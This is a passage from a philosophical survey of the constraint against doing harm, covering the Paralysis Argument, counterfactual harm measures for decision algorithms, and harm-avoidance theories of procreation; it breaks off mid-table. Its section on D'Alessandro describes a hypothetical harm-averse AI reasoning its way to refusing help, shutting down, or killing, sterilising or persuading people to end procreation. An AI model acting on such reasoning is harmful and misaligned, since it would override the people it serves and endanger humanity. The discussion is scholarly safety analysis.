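Several objections hold that the crash should not count against the driver. James Lenman holds that agents should ordinarily disregard effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed cut-off separates risks that matter from risks that don't. Pressing a button might have a chance of killing one person that is just below the cut-off. Someone who then learned that it had the same chance of killing a million people should reconsider pressing it. This is a good argument against a fixed cut-off, but another version of Lenman's view relies on a difference between the two cases. Pressing the button makes deaths more likely, whereas the driver has no evidence that her trip makes any particular death more likely.

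Perhaps the driver does not do a harm that comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. The trader should refuse even if the dictator would otherwise buy them from a competitor, which suggests that people can do harm through others. Commenting on Southan (2022), in *Paper summary*, emre kaplan objects that selling arms to a killer differs from causing the birth of someone who becomes a murderer. The difference seems real, because the trader knows what the weapons are for. But this reply applies mainly to other people's crimes and is less convincing about accidents, such as a crash caused by a momentary lapse of attention.

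The causal chain is also extremely long and complicated, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this is no excuse. They describe a magician's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. If you press the button on top, the mechanisms run and a spectator in the front row dies. You have killed her, however complicated the process. Some commenters have proposed discounting harm by how indirectly the agent causes it, but this would also excuse you for killing the spectator. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, thinks the constraint should cover only harms that are foreseeable or follow directly from the act, but she concludes that no plausible limit of this kind excludes the harms in the Paralysis Argument.

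Another objection is that the driver cannot harm people who exist only because she drove, if harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many philosophers reject this account of harm, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected existed only because of the drive. Even on Wiblin and Harris's shorter estimate, there is time for hundreds of crashes that kill people who would have existed anyway.

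Sitting still might also count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. On Jonathan Bennett's analysis, you make something happen if explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Staying motionless rules out nearly all of them, so you bring about any future that depends on your staying motionless. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the whole course of history may depend on your stillness although no single event in it does, because each event might also have happened after most of the other things you could have done. They are not sure that the argument recommends immobility, but they think any alternative, such as living without plans or intentions, would be nearly as unattractive.

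If sitting still counted as doing harm, both options in the arithmetic would score −1,000 and the choice would depend only on the groceries. Unruh doubts that this would satisfy non-consequentialists. An agent who cannot avoid doing harm should presumably do as little of it as possible, and trying to reduce unpredictable future harm could take over her life.

### Prospects against results

The most promising reply accepts that the driver does harm but denies that the constraint applies. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the act does not increase anyone's risk, judged beforehand, of suffering harm. The drive is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Its harms are therefore no harder to justify than those the driver would allow by staying at home, so she is permitted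 to drive to buy groceries.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider a similar reply, that an act is justifiable to everyone if it makes nobody's prospects worse and improves someone's. They reject it because of a case from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian when running him over is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. If five patients a year would die because an ordinary ambulance braked, the new one would kill one pedestrian a year instead, and all 10,000 residents face the same risks, then the new ambulance lowers each resident's yearly risk of death from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town would be wrong to use it.

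That verdict is not decisive, since vaccination programmes can also kill a few people while improving everyone's prospects, and few people want to forbid them. One could also apply the test again at the moment of the collision, when a particular pedestrian's risk rises sharply, but the driver has no such later choice to make. MacAskill seems to have had more sympathy for the reply than the paper suggests. According to Wiblin and Harris, he was most optimistic about it in 2020, although it would bring people closer to consequentialism than they might realise.

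Suppose you can earn $10 by rolling dice that are equally likely to save someone or kill someone. If the saved and the killed both come at random from the same population, rolling the dice raises nobody's risk, so Unruh's view permits it. People who find this shocking may be imagining that the dice rescue someone who is already dying and kill someone healthy. In that case, rolling raises healthy people's risk and the constraint applies.

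The arms trader is a harder case for Unruh. The dictator will get his weapons anyway, so the sale raises nobody's risk, and something other than the constraint, perhaps the trader's knowing complicity, must explain why he should refuse. If the test were instead the risk of suffering harm *at this agent's hands*, the constraint would apply to the trader again, but it would also apply to the driver, because going out raises the chance that she is the one who does the harm.

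Judging by prospects also makes the verdict depend on what the agent knows. If she draws one of a thousand names to bear a loss, each person has a one-in-a-thousand risk until she reads the slip, and then one person is certain to lose. An agent who may impose small risks but not certain losses therefore has a reason not to read it. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, views based on prospects give moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are, while views based on results give the wrong verdicts on risks imposed on whole societies. For example, a rule about results could forbid running an airline, because sooner or later a plane will crash.

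In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'* (Pablo, 2021), MichaelStJules doubts that most non-consequentialists ever accepted the constraint in the Paralysis Argument. He or she suggests that they would instead limit each person's probability of suffering harm, limit each person's expected harm, or require that each person's expected gains roughly match their expected losses. The drive should pass all of these tests. But a limit on each person's probability or expected harm is a poor test for the button, because it disregards how many people might die together. If the limit is one in a million, a slightly smaller chance of killing a million people together is as acceptable as the same chance of killing one. Requiring expected gains to match expected losses avoids this problem, because it forbids pressing the button in both cases unless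 everyone at risk gets enough in return.

All these tests have trouble with existential harm. Suppose an act is sure to create one miserable child, who is equally likely to be any of a trillion possible children. Each possible child has only a one-in-a-trillion risk, so a limit on individual risks allows the act. MichaelStJules proposes adding up the expected harms to all possible people. This correctly forbids the act, but the constraint then no longer protects each person separately.

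### Intended harm

Chappell's *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints cover only harms the agent intends or uses as a means. A shopper neither intends a distant crash nor needs one to get her groceries, so this restriction avoids paralysis. Like Unruh's reply, O'Brien's suggestion limits the third premise.

The narrower constraint, however, permits too much. In Philippa Foot's example, you are driving to rescue five people from the tide, and the only path is so narrow that you would have to run over someone walking on it. That person's death would not help you save the five, and you would be glad to find the path empty, yet most people think you must stop. Chappell guesses that most non-consequentialists want a constraint that covers this case, but a broader constraint again risks forbidding almost all action.

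Chappell suspects that intuitions about constraints mostly track how vivid the victim is. You can see the walker, but you know the victims of future crashes only as statistics. If vividness is a poor reason for counting some harms more than others, the constraint against running over the walker may be no better founded than one against going shopping. But the cases also differ in that driving on makes the walker's death nearly certain, whereas going shopping barely changes anyone's chances of dying. Unruh's test therefore separates the two cases without relying on vividness.

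### Working for the distant future

MacAskill and Mogensen favour a different response. Their argument assumes that the benefits an agent can aim at are small compared with the unforeseeable effects of her acts, but someone working to prevent human extinction aims at benefits on the same scale as those effects. They cite Nick Bostrom's calculation that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Such work could be permissible even if harms count for more than benefits. Ordinary errands would be permissible only if they served this work, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". A non-consequentialist must either accept this very demanding morality or revise the asymmetries between doing and allowing and between harm and benefit.

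However, the asymmetry between harm and benefit may forbid this work too. Suppose an average future life contains 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm. Each such life adds 40 units if harms and benefits count equally, but subtracts 20 if harms count double. In the second case, an agent who helps humanity survive does more wrong the longer humanity lasts. MacAskill and Mogensen cannot easily say that the agent merely allows these harms, since they hold that someone who saves a child is indirectly responsible for everything the child later does. Their response works only if future benefits are more than twice as large as future harms, or if each person's harms and benefits may offset each other before harms are doubled.

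### A machine that avoids harm

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI governed by standard non-consequentialist ethics need not be safe. Such ethics looks like a promising guide for powerful AI because it contains strong rules against harm, but D'Alessandro thinks some of these rules could count against people existing at all.

Having a child causes someone both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is a harm, causing pleasure is a benefit, and benefits must be dramatically greater than harms to justify an act, then having a child is wrong unless the child's life will contain far more good than bad. David Benatar's argument for anti-natalism, the view that procreation is wrong, depends on most lives being very bad. D'Alessandro's version requires only that lives be like the one with 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm. Many non-consequentialists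 also accept the Procreation Asymmetry, which implies that we have little or no reason to create happy people, so there is little or nothing to weigh against the harms.

The argument is weakest where it counts the pains and pleasures in one life separately. Someone with 100 units of benefit and 60 of harm is 40 units above neutral, and most people would say that the benefit doesn't have to be twice the harm to make up for it. Benatar also has an argument that avoids this objection, based on the harm that people do to others.

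Views based on consent hold that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone who has not agreed to it. Nobody can agree in advance to being born, so these views imply that it is wrong to create a person who will suffer serious harm, while not creating her violates nobody's rights. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Most people would reject a principle requiring extinction, but an AI that was certain of its moral principles might dismiss their objections as unreasonable. Some theories do not add up harms to different people. One such proposal is to choose between two groups by a lottery weighted by their size. If the choice were between losing half the population and losing everyone, the lottery would lead to extinction one time in three.

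An AI that disapproved of procreation might only refuse to assist with it, or switch itself off. Drastic action would become attractive only if the AI expected people to use it to create vast numbers of others, for instance by settling other galaxies. It would also have to be unable to prevent this by shutting down, perhaps because it regards a more obedient successor as its own future self. Finally, the AI would need a rule that required it to minimise the wrongs it commits over time, even by committing one now. Killing or disabling 10<sup>10</sup> people could then seem better than helping to create 10<sup>23</sup>.

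Philosophers disagree about that last condition. Some hold that an agent may violate fewer rights now to avoid violating more later, but Kamm denies this. An AI that agreed with Kamm could not kill anyone for this purpose. D'Alessandro suggests that it might still sterilise everyone, if it judged this permissible compared with the alternative, or persuade people to stop having children. Few moral theories forbid honest persuasion, and convincing a small group of leaders could be enough. He therefore shows that a harm-averse AI could be dangerous under some recognised theories, but not that one probably would be.

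Designers might add an absolute ban on causing serious harm. D'Alessandro points out that virtually every act has some chance of causing it, so an AI that had to avoid every such chance could not act at all. The same follows if the ban covers harmful side effects and small changes spread as in the Paralysis Argument. For example, a self-driving car that waited two seconds at a junction would change who meets whom, and eventually who dies in an accident. Allowing risks below some threshold would let the AI act, but would not determine which of two forbidden acts it should choose when it cannot avoid both, such as causing a thousand deaths or causing extinction. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues more generally that theories giving some reasons absolute priority risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical.

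D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply to the Paralysis Argument. A designer could build on that reply by limiting how much the AI may raise any particular person's risk of early death compared with doing nothing. Butterfly effects would then rarely matter, since they barely change any one person's risk. The designer would still have to specify what counts as doing nothing, which is not obvious for a car already travelling at speed.

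## Counterfactual harm in decision rules

A designer who limits how far a machine may raise anyone's risk must still decide how much harm is worth accepting for a given benefit, and that requires measuring harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define a numerical measure that an algorithm can use. They base it on the common view that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

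Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Since 80 percent survive with either treatment, an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer one. The researchers say that doctors systematically favour the gentle treatment because the risky one kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

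### Harm as a number

Suppose an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, and the outcome is *y*. The harm to the person affected is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*<sub>*d*</sub> = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*d*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that she might have had instead. The default action *d* is the baseline, and *Y*<sub>*d*</sub> is the outcome she would have had under it. P is the probability of that outcome, given what the agent did and what then happened. *U* is her utility. Because of the maximum, cases in which the default would have been worse for her add nothing to the harm. They count separately, as benefit.

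Calculating P requires a causal model, which gives each outcome as a function of the action, the circumstances and a random term for everything else about the person. One keeps that random term fixed, changes the action to the default and calculates the new outcome.

An action's expected harm is the average of *h* over its possible outcomes. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment. The risky treatment kills 20 percent of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, because it cures 80 percent of the half who would have died. The gentle treatment has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50 to 80 percent. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over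 the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any increase in expected harm if expected benefit increases by slightly more.

Their alternative is to maximise the expected value of *U* − λ*h*, where λ measures aversion to harm. With λ = 1, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7. If only the risky treatment were available, an agent with λ above 3 would leave patients untreated, even though treatment would save 30 more patients in every hundred.

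The default depends on the purpose. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging negligence. If the gentle treatment were standard practice, the risky one's expected harm would rise from 0.1 to 0.16, assuming its deaths occur at random among patients.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another example, Alice has made an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return minus a multiple of the variance never makes the trade. Depending on the multiple, it either multiplies the investment by at least 1.6 or cancels it. An assistant that instead subtracts λ times the expected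 harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12. The variance penalty counts Alice's original risk against the trade, although the assistant did not create that risk.

### What outcome statistics leave out

Machine learning systems normally score each combination of action, circumstances and outcome, then choose the action with the highest average score. Richens and colleagues call this a factual objective, because one can calculate it from what actually happens. Examples include expected utility and rewards learned from human feedback.

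"Counterfactual Harm" calls an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Its main theorem concerns a default action and two others. It assumes that the best outcome of each action is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others, and that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective (one that depends only on what actually happens), the way actions produce outcomes can change so that an optimal policy for that objective takes a strictly harmful action, even if the agent is retrained in the changed environment.

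Two hospitals can illustrate the reasoning. In both, half of untreated patients survive, and a red pill and a blue pill each raise survival to 80 percent. In the first hospital, everyone who dies after taking the red pill would have died anyway, while deaths after the blue pill occur at random and so include patients who would have lived untreated. In the second hospital, the pills' effects are reversed. The survival statistics are the same in both hospitals, so a factual objective must give each pill the same score in both. If it favours red, it is strictly harmful in the second hospital, and if it favours blue, it is strictly harmful in the first. If the pills tie, choosing the harmful one is still optimal. Human raters could teach the system to penalise deaths after the blue pill, but it would then choose wrongly in the second hospital. The assumption about best and worst outcomes ensures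 that one can construct such ties in expected utility.

An agent that maximises *U* − λ*h* with a positive λ never takes a strictly harmful action, because the less harmful alternative would score higher. But it needs the correct causal model to calculate *h*.

The theorem shows only that the agent does harm in some environment, not that such an environment is likely. An agent that maximises the person's own expected utility takes a strictly harmful action only when a less harmful one has exactly the same expected utility. The theorem's statement also omits a necessary exception for an agent rewarded only for taking the default action. Such an agent never does harm by this definition, whatever the environment, though it is useless whenever the default is bad.

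Near-ties matter more in practice, because an agent may do much more harm for a tiny gain when two options are almost equally good. Richens and colleagues studied a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a zero dose as the default. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Giving up 0.2 percent of the average improvement in symptoms halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 percent cut it by 90 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumption that a patient's random variation would have been the same at any dose, and trials cannot test that assumption.

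Penalising variance also led to a lower dose, because results varied more at higher doses. But if the environment changed so that results varied widely among untreated patients and treatment reduced the variation, the same penalty would select a dose with lower expected utility and more expected harm than the dose that was best on average.

### A default level of welfare

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, roughly what the person can reasonably expect. An action harms her if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. The size of the harm is the gap between her actual utility and either the default or the alternative's utility, whichever is lower. If several alternatives would have been better, the largest gap counts.

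For example, suppose the customary tip on a restaurant bill is $20. A customer who has only $5 does not harm the waiter by leaving all of it, but leaving $1 would harm the waiter by $4. A customer with $30 harms nobody by leaving $20, though the waiter would be better off with $30.

Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative and use the utility of a cure as the default. The gentle treatment harms 16 percent of patients, because 20 percent die after it and the risky treatment would have saved four-fifths of those. The risky treatment harms all 20 percent whom it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway, because the treatment was the actual cause of death. Giving no treatment harms 46 percent, because half of untreated patients die and 92 percent of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

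On Richens and colleagues' measure, giving no treatment harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues object that someone minimising harm would then prefer no treatment to the risky treatment. This is a good objection to minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues also count benefits, so their agent would still treat patients unless λ were large.

Choosing a default utility also requires a judgement, and that judgement can change which option is less harmful even if the probabilities and outcomes stay the same. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at utility 0.5, while surgery either restores her to 1 or, with a small probability *p*, kills her, which has utility 0. If the default is 1 because she can expect full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5 because she has grown used to the medicine, the medicine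 does no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medicine is less harmful.

### Adding up harm to a group

The simplest way to measure harm to a group is to add up each member's expected harm. This requires a common unit and ignores who bears the harm. A policy that is certain to kill one particular person has the same total as one that gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, though many people find the first worse because it singles someone out.

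Beckers and colleagues consider replacing each probability with a weight, since people often exaggerate small risks or ignore them. Exaggerating them would not explain the dislike of singling someone out, because it makes the policy that spreads the risk look worse. But Beckers and colleagues use weights to explain an apparent circle in judgements about harm, which comes from Alastair Norcross. He compares three events:

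- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have moderate headaches.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

Norcross thinks most people consider one death worse than any number of headaches. They also seem to consider a headache worse than a small risk of death, since they will drive to a shop for painkillers and accept about that risk on the road. But if a poisonous gas imposed the same risk on five million people in a city, they would consider that worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that people weigh the two risks differently. They treat the familiar danger of driving as zero and exaggerate the danger of the gas, so their preferences are not circular.

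This is plausible as psychology but doubtful as advice to a government, because either risk would kill five people on average. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, which increased deaths. They suspect that accepting familiar risks may sometimes be reasonable, because people value being able to drive. But a policymaker could count that value as a benefit and still count the expected deaths.

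To protect groups, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty to a policy's total harm if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set margin. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The population's average is 0.01. If all the victims belong to a listed minority of 10,000, that group's average is 0.1. With a margin of 0.05 and a penalty of 500, the policy scores 1,500 instead of 1,000. A policy that chose its 1,000 victims at random from the whole population would avoid the penalty.

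Someone has to list the protected groups in advance. Otherwise nearly every policy would incur the penalty, because the people with above-average expected harm form a group that does badly unless the policy imposes the same expected harm on everybody. The list can include small groups, such as every set of up to five people, to protect individuals from being singled out. But if every option harms some listed group too much, every option incurs the penalty and the choice depends on totals again. A fixed penalty also raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh one death, but enough headaches still outweigh it.

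### Nobody observes both outcomes

Error rates are a poor measure of harm to a group, but at least a court can count errors. Nobody can count the patients a treatment has harmed, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, use a trial in which 49 percent of treated patients and 21 percent of untreated patients recover. Both columns below fit those results:

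| Patients out of 100 who would recover | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| with or without treatment | 21 | 0 |
| only if treated (treatment benefits them) | 28 | 49 |
| only if untreated (treatment harms them) | 0 | 21 |
| in neither case | 51 | 30 |

If the recovery rate is *p* with treatment and *q* without it, the share of patients harmed lies between max(0, *q* − *p*) and min(*q*, 1 − *p*). A larger trial would estimate *p* and *q* more precisely but would not narrow this range.

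The range can affect the decision. Suppose a doctor counts each patient harmed three times as heavily as each patient helped. She should treat in the left column, where 28 patients benefit and none are harmed, but not in the right column, where the 21 patients harmed count as 63 and outweigh the 49 helped.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl proposed narrowing the range with records of patients who chose their own treatment. In one of their invented examples, the trial results for men are those above, and the records show that 70 percent of men choose treatment. Men who choose treatment and recover make up 49 percent of all men. The same percentage would recover if all men were treated, so the men who refuse treatment would never recover with it. Men who refuse treatment and recover make up 21 percent of all men, which is also the recovery rate if no men are treated, so the men who choose treatment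 would never recover without it. Treatment therefore benefits exactly 49 percent of men and harms exactly 21 percent. Such precision is exceptional because it requires being able to tell for certain, from patients' choices, what would happen to them under one of the options.

### Whether extra weight on harm costs lives

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". If the doctor in this example does not know what a man would choose, counting harm three times as heavily leads her to withhold treatment, and the recovery rate falls from 49 to 21 percent. If she does know, she can treat only the men who would choose treatment, and 70 percent recover. Ordinary decision theory recommends this without giving harm extra weight. Dawid and Senn also doubt that trial participants and patients in the records are similar enough to combine the data.

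Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point about policy, that in general more people will die if policymakers give extra weight to harm. They add that patients will almost never learn whether a treatment harmed them, so nobody can directly check whether the policy worked as intended. When data give only a range, analysts also have to decide how to choose within it, and reasonable methods can lead to different treatments.

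Mueller and Pearl replied that only a counterfactual analysis would detect the harm to men, because the trial's average shows a benefit. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that an ordinary analysis of the same records also detects it, because treatment raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would refuse it. They prove that for a binary treatment and outcome, the combined data establish that treatment harms someone if and only if the data show average harm among those who would choose it or among those who would refuse it. The proof does not establish how much weight harm should have once it is detected.

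The critics are right about the men's case. A man about whom the doctor knows nothing more has a 49 percent chance of recovery with treatment and a 21 percent chance without it. Since treatment does not raise his risk, even Unruh's version of the constraint against doing harm would permit it. Giving extra weight to harm is easier to defend when it means giving up little, as in the choice between the gentle and the risky treatment.

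Giving more weight to harm caused than to harm prevented may also be easier to defend when the agent is coercing people. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds to an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette, in which one option carries a 1/6 chance of death and the other a 1/7 chance. Suppose the two outcomes are independent, and the player gives half as much credit for a life saved by choosing the safer option as for one saved by choosing the more dangerous option. She should then choose the more dangerous option, which seems absurd. But suppose instead that a judge can release a defendant, with a 1/6 chance of a new arrest, or demand cash bail, with a 1/7 chance. Bail then prevents an arrest for 14 percent of defendants and causes one for 12 percent. The judge might reasonably care more about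 the defendants who were arrested because of the court's own coercion. In roulette, neither option is a default, so there is no similar reason to favour one.

### Circles and changing baselines

Giving weight to counterfactual harm can also produce circular rankings. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to manage tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

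| | Outcomes and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 4 with probability 5/6, 1 with probability 1/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 5 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics are better than doing nothing for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But doing nothing is better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move from doing nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm more patients than they help compared with doing nothing.

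The circle arises because the baseline changes at each step. If the baseline is always no treatment, Richens and colleagues' proposed formula gives each option a single score, which rules out circles. Koch and colleagues prove more generally that someone can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, if they rank what happens together with what would have happened under every other option. The apparent violations come from ignoring what would have happened. The proof shows that such preferences are consistent, but not that they are good.

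Treatment data are enough to calculate expected utility in every population only if utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under one option. A utility that gives extra weight to harm does not have this form, because harm depends jointly on the same person's outcomes under two options. With only two options, any utility of this form leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility function. A rule for deciding whether to treat therefore either makes the same choices as an ordinary utility function or depends, in some populations, on facts that the data cannot supply. With three or more options, some utilities of this form lead to choices that no ordinary utility function would produce.

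### What an AI's behaviour reveals about harm

An outside observer has a similar problem working out how much harm an AI system expects to do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the system maximises expected utility using an internal causal model. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where people have observed the system. Two such models can give the same predictions for all these effects but different answers about who would have done better under another decision.

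Observation therefore puts only lower and upper limits on the harm the system expects a decision to do. If utility is either 0 or 1, with an average of *p* under the decision and *q* under the baseline, their definition of harm gives the same limits as in the medical trial, max(0, *q* − *p*) and min(*q*, 1 − *p*). The formula they print is different and appears to be a mistake, because it gives a harm of 1 when *p* and *q* are both 1, even though nobody can be worse off in that case.

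These limits apply only to the setting already observed. For new settings, Bellot and colleagues prove results about the system's choices instead of its expected harm. If observers know exactly which variable will change and what value it will take, they can sometimes rule out a decision. In one example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments, and its new patients all take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set value. Observers can't rule out either treatment, because two internal models fit everything the system has done so far but lead to opposite choices for these patients.

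If observers know only that some part of the environment will work differently, and have no data from the new setting, they cannot rule out any decision, however long they have watched the system. They also no longer know *p* and *q*, so they cannot use the formula to narrow down the harm the system expects to do there.

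## A 2026 theorem against harm-avoidance theories

The measures of harm in the previous section do not cover decisions about whether to create someone, since that person would not exist under some of the options. Most people firmly believe that, if nobody else's welfare is at stake, it is wrong to create a person who will be miserable but not wrong to refrain from creating a person who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the Procreation Asymmetry.

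Avoiding harm seems to explain why we should not create miserable people but need not create happy ones. A miserable person suffers an existential harm, which the agent could have avoided by not creating her. If the agent does not create a happy person, nobody exists to be harmed. Harm-avoidance theories generalise this explanation. They hold that in choices about who exists and how well they live, an option that results in no comparative or existential harm is always permissible. They set aside everything else that might matter, such as promises or the agent's special obligations to her family.

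A harm-avoidance theory also needs a rule for choices in which every option harms someone, and philosophers have proposed several. In a March 2026 working paper, Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek argue that none of these rules can work, because the central commitment of harm-avoidance theories conflicts with four other plausible conditions.

### Minimising total harm

The simplest rule is to minimise total harm, measuring each person's harm against the option that is best for her. In Ross's case from the first section, the totals are as follows:

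| | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | does not exist | 9 |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

The rule requires Option 1, although it is worse for Anne than Option 2 and better for nobody. If Option 3 were unavailable, Option 2 would harm nobody and the rule would require it instead. Adding Option 3, a terrible option that nobody should choose, therefore makes it wrong to create Bob with a good life. Only Bob's own shortfall counts against Option 2, and Bob would presumably prefer a good life that could have been better to no life. The philosopher Joe Horton calls this a backfiring objection.

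The problem also arises in ordinary life. McDermott (2019), in *Harms and objections*, objects that the rule makes it wrong to create happy people whenever some of them could have been happier at the others' expense. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, gives the example of a woman in the early stages of a pregnancy with twins. She can divide her attention so that Amy has a welfare level of 99 and Bobby 100, or the other way round. Either division harms one twin, who has 1 less than he or she could have had. Ending the pregnancy harms neither, so the rule requires her to end it.

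### Two repairs and their common failure

McDermott and Horton both replace the rule with one about objections. An option is permissible if and only if nobody can reasonably object to it, and only people it harms can object.

On McDermott's theory, a person's objection is reasonable if some alternative would be better for her and would do less total harm. Bob cannot reasonably object to Option 2, because the only option that is better for him has a total harm of 2,010. Neither twin can reasonably object to the division of attention, because reversing it would do just as much harm. The theory still permits Option 1 in Ross's case, because Anne's preferred alternative does more total harm, but no longer requires it.

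Horton's theory, published in 2021, is more complicated. A person can reasonably object to an option if she has not consented to it and some alternative passes four tests:

- It is better for her.
- It gives a larger total of welfare to the people who exist under the option she objects to, counting anyone absent as zero.
- Its own total welfare is larger than that of the option she objects to.
- Nobody can reasonably object to it.

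In Ross's case this leaves only Option 2. Anne can object to Option 1, because Option 2 raises her from 1 to 10 and the total from 1 to 20, and no one can reasonably object to Option 2. Bob cannot object to it, because Option 3 lowers the total to −1,000.

Thornley found in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that the third test as originally worded, on its most natural reading, compared the two options only for the people who exist under the alternative. Suppose Amy has 100 whatever happens, and the agent can add any number of people at −500. Under the alternative of not adding them, only Amy exists and she has the same 100, so the alternative fails the test and nobody can object to creating the others. Horton told Thornley that he had meant to compare the totals, as in the list above.

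Campbell and Kaczmarek found a problem that affects both theories even after this correction:

| | Ella | Fred | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | does not exist | 10 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| Option 3 | −10 | 1,000 | 11 |

Under Option 1 only Ella exists, and she is miserable, while under Option 2 she and Fred both have good lives. Yet both theories permit Option 1. On McDermott's theory, Ella's objection to Option 1 fails because Option 2 does 999 units of harm. The theory even requires Option 1, because Fred can object to Option 2 and Ella can object to Option 3. Option 3 is better for Fred than Option 2 and does less harm, and Option 1 is better for Ella than Option 3 and does one unit less harm.

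On Horton's theory, nobody can object to Option 3, since it has by far the largest total. Fred can therefore object to Option 2, so Option 2 fails the fourth test when Ella appeals to it, and she cannot object to Option 1.

One might amend Horton's theory so that Ella's objection succeeds. If Fred's objection also succeeds, only Option 3 is left, and the agent must give Ella −10 even though she objected to getting −9. If Fred's objection fails, the same reasoning seems to defeat such objections however many people are in Fred's position and however much each of them loses. The theorem shows that every harm-avoidance theory faces this choice.

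### The five conditions

The theorem has five conditions:

- **Harmless Permission:** An option that results in no comparative or existential harm is permissible.
- **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition:** Suppose everyone who exists under one option is miserable, while another option gives the same people, and some additional people, good lives at a single welfare level. Then the first option is impermissible.
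- **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance:** Suppose option A harms at most one person, option B is even worse for her, and B is not required when A is the only alternative. Then B does not become required when more options are available, provided she is still the only person whom A harms.
- **Limit Permissible Harm:** A permissible option cannot exceed every alternative without limit in both the number of people it harms and how much it harms each of them.
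- **No Dilemmas:** At least one option is permissible.

In the 2026 paper's formal statement of Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, the person is worse off under A, but the explanation and the proof require her to be worse off under B. The statement in the 2024 version is correct.

A harm-avoidance theory is one that accepts Harmless Permission. This condition does not cover choices about which of several people to create, because many philosophers think it is wrong to create someone with a barely good life instead of someone else with a much better one, even if neither choice harms anybody.

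For the proof, replace Fred with *n* people:

| | Ella | *n* others |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −9 | do not exist |
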